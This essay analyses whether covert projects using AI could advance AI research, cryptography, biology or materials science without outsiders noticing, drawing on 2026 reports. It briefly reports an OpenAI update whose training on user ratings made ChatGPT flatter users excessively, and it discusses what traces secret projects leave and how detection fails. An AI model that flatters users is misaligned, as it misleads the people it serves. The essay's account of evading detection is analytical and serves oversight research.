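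The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and nobody has observed such a slowdown. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast software is improving now. The estimate also covers only a tenfold cut in compute, while many covert projects would face a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025.

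How much a sixfold slowdown matters depends on whether the covert project's rivals are still advancing. In an open race, the project would fall too far behind to catch up. If an agreement stopped its rivals for ten years, it could take six years to make one year's progress and still be ahead of them.

### How much of the research AI does now

Automated researchers would let a covert project employ fewer people, but they need chips to run on. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their AI development is automated. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Its AI model Claude then investigated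 how the company did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how much of that work AI did.

By one measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

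The figure depends on Claude's ratings of Claude, and it measures who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. OpenAI describes a similar position in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says it has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects bottlenecks elsewhere to hold back the overall pace.

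Choosing good experiments matters most to a project with few chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the paper compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

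Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching scores comparable to the experts' with 2.3 times less computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 2.3 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that a model with twice the efficiency can finish in half the time on the same hardware, but that doesn't mean it needs only half the hardware.

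All eight problems had a numerical score and gave quick feedback. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on untidier tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and they did less well. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

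The two sets of results are compatible. A covert project could already automate much of the work of improving a score that a computer can calculate, but it would still need capable people to decide which scores are worth improving and to notice when a good score means little.

### Learning without users

A company with a public product sees what people ask for, which answers they like and where the system fails. A covert project would lack most of this information. If Reed is right that AI learns most skills only by doing real work, the loss would probably be severe, though it would vary greatly between skills.

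A developer can obtain some of this feedback privately. In 2022, for example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions using ratings and sample answers from about 40 contractors. A hidden project could hire that many people, but most of the requests OpenAI's contractors worked on came from customers trying earlier versions. Contractors could write the requests themselves, but those would reflect what 40 people thought users might want.

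More feedback doesn't always improve a model, either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. The company had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and concluded that this had probably contributed to the flattery.

A covert project may need public users less for AI research than for any other skill, because its own staff would use the AI for that work. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Anthropic found its 15,000 tasks in its own files. A small project would have fewer such records, but it could still learn from every failed program or disappointing training run, and a computer could score many of the results.

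Selling, negotiating and managing are harder to learn in private because they depend on how strangers react. A government could have its civil servants use the system, which would provide realistic office work but not a market. A project to build an AI that could run a company would probably have to let it deal with outsiders, perhaps under another name, but a project only to build better AI researchers might never need to.

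### If a new kind of AI needed little compute

All these estimates depend on AI continuing to develop roughly as it has, with large neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects it to come instead from an approach closer to how the human brain learns.

Byrnes argues that the brain's ability to master so many subjects, including ones that didn't exist when it evolved, points to a fairly simple core method of learning that researchers have yet to discover. He guesses that once an AI based on this method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of further research and very little compute. Five people could do that work in six years. Outsiders who heard about the project might see nothing worrying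 until near the end.

An efficient AI design may take a huge number of failed experiments to discover. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, and that a person can learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, but it doesn't show that a small team could find out how. Evolution shaped the brain's starting design over hundreds of millions of years, and neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without finding a method that engineers could copy.

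The history of the transformer only partly supports Byrnes. A few people with eight chips produced an idea that changed the field, but it became powerful only after others had used millions of times more compute on it. Byrnes expects the next big idea to need no such increase in compute, but AI has no example of that yet. The TasteVal results also make it harder to dismiss language models as a dead end, although another approach could need less compute even if language models succeed.

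A breakthrough of this kind by a small group seems less likely than continued progress with large models, but it would be very hard to guard against. Inspectors could account for every large data centre in the world and still miss a handful of people with a few ordinary machines.

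## Secret progress in mathematics and cryptography

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the premise that progress requires real-world experiments. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on laboratory results, and a computer can check any proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Within mathematics, secrecy matters most in cryptography, the study of codes that keep data private and show who sent it. Someone who learns to break a widely used code can read other people's messages until those people stop using it, so the discovery is most valuable while it stays secret.

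The cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) how people check new cryptographic attacks. If an attack works in full and runs in a few hours, its discoverer can send the program to anyone who doubts it. If the attack only makes a very hard task somewhat less hard, its discoverer needs a proof. The proof assistant Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but experts often still have to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. A covert project could do all of these checks with a computer and perhaps a few good mathematicians.

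### Two discoveries that stayed secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies and embassies went to great trouble to deliver keys safely. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal paper that the sender and receiver might not need to share a secret. The receiver could give everyone a key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis didn't know what mathematics would make this possible. Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ, worked it out in an evening in 1973, and their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a second method the next year.

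Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same idea, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method and later protected much of the internet's commerce. GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Outsiders could have noticed almost nothing. A few people wrote memos at GCHQ, which already employed mathematicians to do secret work and made little use of the idea in the 1970s, so there was no new equipment to see. Diffie heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982, but got only a hint. His and Hellman's publication had already ended GCHQ's head start, but it hadn't revealed that GCHQ had discovered the idea first.

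The second discovery left a public trace. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It relies on fixed tables of numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, had reviewed the design, and neither it nor IBM would fully explain how the designers chose the tables. Hellman and other outside researchers saw that the tables weren't random and suspected that somebody had hidden a weakness in them.

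In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis, a general way of attacking ciphers by comparing the encrypted versions of similar messages. It worked well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994. His team had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept quiet, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that threatened many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

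Experts therefore saw the evidence of a secret discovery but mistook a protection for sabotage, so the recognition premise failed in this case. Even this evidence existed only because IBM wanted DES to withstand the attack. If IBM and the NSA had used the technique only against other people's ciphers, the published tables would have contained no sign of it.

We can't tell from these two cases how often such secrets last. We know about them only because the people who kept them eventually spoke, and any discovery that a government still keeps secret is missing from the record.

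### HAWK and the lattice papers

In July 2026 Anthropic showed how cheap such a discovery can now be. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist future quantum computers that could break much of today's cryptography. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* puts the research time at about 60 hours, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the usage costs at about $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk.

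The model tested the attack on a deliberately weak version of HAWK. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in a few hours on one server. No outside observer could have picked out that server from the millions in use. But the $100,000 covered only the use of an existing model. A covert project that had to build its own Mythos Preview would still have to hide the chips used to train it.

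The next case involved mathematics that could not be tested by experiment. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie several of the new quantum-resistant codes. One paper describes a new quantum attack on some of these codes, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even against the weakest version of the current standards. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2<sup>265</sup> atoms. The attack matters because of what it implies about the underlying mathematics, and the evidence for it is a proof that Lean has checked. AI models also compared the formal statements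 with the papers, so even that part of the checking needed few people.

Anthropic failed to keep the lattice results quiet until publication. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a panel of independent cryptographers, the company shared the results with several CIRG members on November 16. Martin writes that rumours built for two weeks before the papers came out. The dates suggest that the rumours began at about the time outsiders first saw the work, though they don't show who started them.

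The rumours were also wrong about what Anthropic had found. People on social media claimed that AI had broken RSA. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes another rumour, that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Outsiders were right that there was a secret, but anyone who acted on the rumours would have prepared for the wrong thing.

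### The weaknesses that nobody has published

Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2, two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant codes.

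The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was valid and separate from the lattice work. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). NIST (2026), which sets civilian cryptographic standards in the United States, said it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

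Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had promptly told the government. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They intend to finish moving their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

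The secret seems to have held for at least a month. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since October and Google's since November, both at the NSA's request. The first press report of a pause, which concerned OpenAI, appeared on November 30. If the discoveries prompted the pause at Anthropic, the company and the government had known about them for at least one to two months by then.

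Satellite images would have shown nothing unusual during that time. The companies test their models on computers they already own, so testing a model's ability to break codes requires no new building or special purchase. The public found out because of how people responded to the discovery. Researchers had to stop work, which frustrated some of them. The NSA had to ask many network operators and suppliers to replace their codes, which it could hardly do in secret. Investors also reacted, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

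All this revealed that a discovery existed but not what it was. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret. Other experts are looking for clues in the government's advice. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, compares the codes that the NSA still accepts with those it wants removed, and infers which areas of mathematics have probably seen an advance and which haven't.

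His reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA never described the unwanted codes as broken and had never approved any of them for these networks. Hellman and his colleagues faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when an agency wouldn't explain a public document that could be explained in several ways.

### Would a silent project have shown the same signs?

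Nearly every public sign of the December discovery came from people trying to limit the harm it could do. A project that wanted to exploit the same weaknesses would have had no reason to report them, pause its research or ask anyone to upgrade.

A government that had secretly found weaknesses in its own codes would have some reason to replace them, because a rival might find the same weaknesses. A sudden replacement might give the government away, but outsiders would struggle to interpret it. Bellovin recalls that in 2005 the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to a newer kind of code, and that in 2015 it advised those who hadn't yet switched not to spend much on doing so, citing the need to prepare for quantum computers. Some cryptographers wondered whether the NSA had secretly learned to break the newer codes, but the advice alone didn't show whether it had. A change would be even less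 conspicuous now that quantum-resistant encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic, by Whitehouse's estimate.

Acting on decoded messages can also arouse suspicion, because the victim may notice that an opponent knows too much. But Britain and its allies read a great deal of German Enigma traffic during the Second World War, and German officials investigating suspicious losses repeatedly concluded that the machine was secure. The public learned the full story only in the 1970s.

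Someone may even have found the weaknesses before the AI companies did and kept them secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them, and says only people with access to classified information can answer. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts against prior knowledge, though an agency that had been exploiting a weakness might not have told even its allies. If the NSA did know, outsiders recognised no sign of it.

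The main limit on such secrets is that somebody else may make the same discovery. Ellis's idea took about six years to reappear in public and IBM's technique about sixteen. In 2026 two companies found weaknesses in deployed codes within months, and a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method. Soghoian, who opposes the NSA's request for a pause, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources noted that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

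Rediscovery shortens the time a covert project has to exploit a finding, because the people who rediscover it may warn everyone. It doesn't help anyone find the project, just as Diffie and Hellman's paper didn't lead readers to GCHQ. Rediscovery is also a weaker safeguard against a project far ahead of everyone else, because others might take years to reproduce its results.

New rules could make even well-meaning discoverers harder to notice. According to the same Reuters story, the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work and to demand the first look at significant findings. The government might still have to warn people to change their codes, but it would have more control over when and how much it told them.

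Cryptography may also make mathematical secrets seem to come out sooner than they usually do. A broken code forces banks, software companies and governments to act, but most other discoveries don't. If a covert project found a way to train AI with a tenth of the compute, nobody would have to replace anything, and the project could start using the method on the chips it already had.

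## Biology: what has to be tested in a laboratory

Biologists can seldom check an idea on a computer the way mathematicians can check a proof. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of putting a plant gene into *E. coli*, the bacterium biologists know best. Nobody can reliably say whether the bacterium will make a working protein from the gene until somebody tries it. To get results in biology, a covert project would therefore have to do laboratory work or pay someone else to do it. The amount ranges from a few dozen small samples for some new molecules to trials on thousands of patients for a medicine.

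### Why calculation falls short

Many of the measurements that a calculation would need don't exist. *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes that code for proteins, and biologists don't know what hundreds of them do. Most methods record a cell's molecules at a single moment, so there is little data on how they change from one second to the next. Several research groups are trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model that could stand in for a real one, but McCarty thinks they will first need to learn much more from experiments on real cells.

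The parts of a living thing also affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. When scientists removed a gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40% died soon after birth, while the rest survived and looked normal. Cells often have other proteins that can do a missing protein's work. Any single outcome predicted from the gene alone would have been wrong for many of the mice.

Experiments have to wait for biological processes. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Experiments also fail for reasons that nobody thought to write down. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory in London took six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its projects. A simulation would have missed this unless its designers had thought to include the gasket.

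Some of what biologists know is manual skill. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has operated on the brains of hundreds of mice and struggles to teach an undergraduate the surgery. Every skull is slightly different, and she adjusts to each one by sight and feel. Scientists call this tacit knowledge, and an AI would not find it in any published paper.

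These obstacles already slow scientists who use AI. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The researchers recruited people through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented.

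AI could reduce the number of experiments a project needs by choosing better ones, but it does this less well in biology than in AI research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to the moment of a decision and asked what to do next. It marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The marking could penalise an agent for having a better idea than the laboratory's, but the contrast with TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts, is still large. For now, a covert biology project would probably need experienced biologists to keep the number of experiments down.

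### A few dozen tests for a new protein

Computing has saved more laboratory work in protein design than in any other part of biology. Designers often want a binder, a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target protein, because many medicines work by attaching to something in the body. Early projects made and tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. In a typical project today, 10 to 15% of designs bind, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026).

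Anthropic had two Claude models design binders for 15 targets, with no human help on any design decision. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and the models succeeded against 14 of the targets. The rate was highest, at 35%, when Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) also reports that 49% of the designs that Claude ranked first for a target bound. Biohub, a research organisation with its own protein model, reports rates of 36 to 88% for small binders against five targets, and 15 to 29% for designs based on antibodies. The two groups mostly worked on different targets, so these figures don't show whose method is better.

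If every design had an independent 27% chance of binding, a project would need to make only ten for a 95% chance of at least one binder. At 12%, it would need 24. In practice, the chance depends heavily on the target. For some targets, up to 90% of Claude's designs bound, but none of its 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP did. The project learned which targets had gone well only from the laboratory results.

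Neither the computing nor the testing was conspicuous. The largest runs could use up to 12,500 H100-hours over two days, or about 260 H100s running continuously. That is under 3% of the size at which *How to Catch a GPU* expects outsiders to notice a hidden facility. Horsman (2026) stresses in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude operated specialist design programs, which anyone can download, rather than working out the proteins from first principles. He guesses that the laboratory tests cost another $100,000 or more.

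Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made and tested the proteins. Twist Bioscience finished 1,260 of them in less than three weeks. Anthropic shuffled the designs so that neither company knew which model had produced each one. Twist did know who the customer was. A project that used such a company would leave it with a record of at least an order, a payment and a set of results. *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) reports that Anthropic used both companies again in October to test 211 proteins intended to attach to scorpion toxins.

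The number of designs tested is a poor guide to how much an outsider could see, because biologists can test many molecules together in one sample. A million tests therefore don't necessarily need a huge laboratory or many technicians. Manifold Bio, an American drug company, tested a million binder designs against 127 targets in a single experiment and found binders for 68% of the targets.

A binder that attaches perfectly to its target may still fail as a medicine, because it may do nothing useful in a patient or cause harm elsewhere in the body.

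### 36,000 tests for a cheaper process

Improving a process can take far more experiments than designing a molecule. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply with a method that uses machinery extracted from cells rather than living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch.

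The robots tested more than 36,000 different mixtures over six rounds. R&D World reports that after six months, the protein cost $422 per gram to make, 40% less than the best earlier result. The technical paper, by Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty and others, also reports a 27% higher yield. These results are for a single protein that laboratories often use as a standard test, and OpenAI has not yet shown that the improvement carries over to other proteins. People still had to handle the chemicals and help improve the laboratory's procedures.

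GPT-5 had access to the relevant papers and still needed thousands of experiments, because the ingredients affect one another in ways that nobody can calculate well. The protein designers had a big advantage because their programs, like AlphaFold, had learned from decades of measured protein structures. No comparable collection exists for these mixtures. A covert project could therefore manage with few experiments where other people have already done the measuring, but would need many elsewhere.

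The task probably required fewer than 36,000 experiments. The robots made each one cheap, so OpenAI and Ginkgo had little reason to limit the number. A project trying to stay small might have accepted a 30% saving after a tenth of the experiments.

### Years of trials for a medicine

Drugs must pass three phases of human trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will normally approve them. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the agency's figures:

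| Phase | People | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2: signs of benefit, side effects | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase shows that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The trials alone can easily take five years.

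As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA expects to decide in early 2027. If it is approved, its status as the first would be disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. Other candidates have failed, including one that its developer dropped in phase 1 and another that failed in an early phase 2 trial. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) argues that the industry's rhetoric has run ahead of its results.

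In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of the AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1 trials had succeeded, better than the industry's usual record. In phase 2, about 40% had succeeded, which is close to normal, though only a handful of drugs had got that far. This may be because AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not at predicting whether hitting a particular target will make sick people better. AI also doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

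Clinical trials involve hospitals, ethics committees, public registers and large numbers of patients, so a company that wants to sell a drug can hardly keep its trials secret. A covert AI project might not want to sell one, and could stop at a promising design. Its owners would then have an unproven drug with a better chance of working than usual.

### A trial with 153 beginners

AI might also help people do laboratory work they have no training for. By early 2025 it was doing very well on written tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet.

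The research organisation Active Site tested whether this help would carry over to a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Each person worked alone in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks ranging from basic measuring to growing cells and working with DNA. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

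Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

AI helped most with cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. In the AI group 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference could just about be chance, but among people who attended nearly every session the gap was 80% to 63%, which is stronger evidence. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In the other tasks, AI users tended to get further but rarely finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

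Because so few participants completed the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them.

The 2025 result is weak evidence about what beginners could do with today's AI, though some people took it as proof that tacit knowledge keeps them out of biology. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reviews the participants' notes and conversations with the AI and finds that it often gave wrong advice, even on a step that required only a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The tacit knowledge explanation does have some support, because both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source, which suggests that watching someone do a task helps more than reading about it.

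The trial is even less informative about a government's covert project, which could employ experienced biologists. It matters more for small groups that have none. But Active Site gave its beginners a fully stocked laboratory, so they never had to find a building, buy equipment or order supplies. A real group would have the most contact with outsiders at those stages.

### Laboratories run by robots

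Automation lets some laboratories do their work with far less space and far fewer people. In Salt Lake City, the drug company Recursion has robots in a former sporting-goods shop that can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California studies the microbes in cows' stomachs with a $1 million automated system that needs only one engineer and one microbiologist. Outsiders who look for a large building with hundreds of scientists may therefore miss an automated laboratory.

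A customer may not need their own laboratory. Ginkgo offers a cloud laboratory, where a scientist anywhere in the world can describe an experiment online, get a price, and receive the results after Ginkgo's robots have run it.

Customers of such a service have to tell the provider what they want done. A technician may leave only a few lines in a notebook, but a robot needs exact instructions, and its computer can log each one along with the time, the materials and the result. Before the robots ran any of GPT-5's experiments, for example, software checked that the machines could physically carry them out. The provider also has the customer's name and payment details. An investigator could learn far more from these records than from a satellite photograph of the roof. But the records belong to a private company, which may have no reason to search them for a hidden AI project and may not be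 free to share them.

A project with its own robots would keep its own logs, but it would still have dealt with the firms that sold and serviced the machines. Big systems are also expensive; Ginkgo supplied one to a US government laboratory in Washington State for $47 million.

Robots can't yet do most kinds of laboratory work. By one estimate in Nautilus, scientists use 8,000 to 10,000 types of instrument, and manufacturers have automated only a few hundred. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says today's systems mostly handle some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Michelle Lee, whose company Medra AI is trying to make general-purpose robots use ordinary laboratory tools, thinks robots could match human dexterity in five to ten years. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, says the field is "not even close". Until robots can do this work,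 a project that needs animal experiments or delicate handwork will need skilled people, any of whom might reveal the project.

### What biological work leaves behind

Biological work leaves more kinds of traces than mathematics does. A laboratory buys equipment and reagents (the chemicals and biological materials that experiments use up), orders DNA, produces waste that needs special treatment, hires people with unusual skills, and sometimes has accidents. Each of these involves someone outside the project. The premise that a project leaves traces therefore holds fairly well in biology, and the weak point is whether anyone would recognize the traces as signs of a covert project.

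Ordinary research leaves the same traces as a covert project. According to McCarty, the United States alone has more than 500,000 life-science researchers. They work for universities, hospitals, drug companies, breweries and farms, and they buy many of the same incubators, freezers and chemicals. Hospitals produce biological waste every day. A job advertisement for a protein chemist could come from any of hundreds of drug companies.

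DNA orders look more promising, because a laboratory that wants to make a newly designed protein generally needs DNA that encodes it, and often buys that DNA from a specialist company. Many of these companies check who their customers are and compare orders with the DNA of dangerous organisms. These checks are a sensible way to look for weapons, but they aren't designed to find AI projects. If a hidden AI system designed a harmless enzyme, the order would pass, and the DNA sequence wouldn't show how good the AI was or who else knew about it.

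Accidents can be more revealing because they bring in doctors and officials from outside the project, as an anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory did in 1979. But they are too rare for anyone to rely on one happening in time, and legitimate laboratories have them too.

It is hard to pick out one covert laboratory among many legitimate ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 biology laboratories, one of which belongs to a covert project. Analysts have a test, based on purchases and hiring, that flags the covert laboratory 90% of the time and a legitimate one 1% of the time. The test would flag about 100 legitimate laboratories and probably the covert one. Investigators could visit all the flagged laboratories if they had the legal right to, but they would still have to work out the purpose of what they found there. The Biological Weapons Convention, which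 has no inspection system, involves the same difficulty because it allows work with dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes and bans it for hostile ones.

Analysts are more likely to spot a covert project when they can combine several traces or know what an organisation normally does. A software company that suddenly bought laboratory robots and recruited virologists would once have stood out. Such activity is becoming less unusual, because Anthropic and OpenAI now publish biology results, commission laboratory tests and work openly with research institutes. If one of them also had a covert biological project, it could order from the same suppliers it uses for its published work.

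## Materials: from predicted to made

A new material, such as an alloy or a battery component, goes through four stages before anyone can use it. Researchers predict that it will be stable, make a sample, confirm that the sample has the properties they want, and learn to produce it in quantity. Only the first stage runs entirely on computers, though software can also suggest recipes and help interpret measurements.

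Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. Chemists made magnesium diboride in the 1950s, and laboratories kept jars of it for decades before physicists in Japan discovered in 2001 that it is a superconductor, meaning it carries current without resistance when cold.

The traces also grow from stage to stage:

| Stage | Where the work happens | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
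| Predicting stability | on computers | nothing beyond the computers |
| Making a sample | in one room with a furnace | small orders of metals and powders |
| Confirming properties | at measuring instruments | an instrument purchase, or records at an outside laboratory |
| Producing in quantity | in a factory | a building, machines, suppliers and staff; about $20 billion of spending for an advanced chip factory |

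### GNoME and the A-Lab

To predict whether a crystal is stable, researchers calculate the energy of its atoms in the proposed arrangement, using approximations like those titotal works with. They then compare that energy with the energy of other compounds the same atoms could form. If no combination of those compounds has lower energy, they expect the crystal to be stable.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated 380,000 of them as stable (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*). Merchant and Cubuk compared the result to 800 years' worth of knowledge, as quoted in Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. Other laboratories had by then independently made 736 of the crystals.

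On the same day, a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and software decides from X-ray measurements whether the intended compound has formed. If it hasn't, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all of GNoME's stable crystals.

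Within months, other chemists had rechecked the data on all 43 of the A-Lab's products, including two that had needed human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none was new, because the A-Lab had misidentified most of them and chemists already knew the rest.

The most common mistake was to identify a known disordered material as a new ordered one. In a disordered material, atoms of different elements are scattered at random over the same positions, as sodium and potassium can be in a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride. The stability calculations instead give each element its own positions, so they can represent a known disordered material as a new ordered one. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues think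 that about two thirds of the claimed successes were known disordered compounds. They argue that a laboratory claiming a new material must check whether known ones would explain its measurements equally well.

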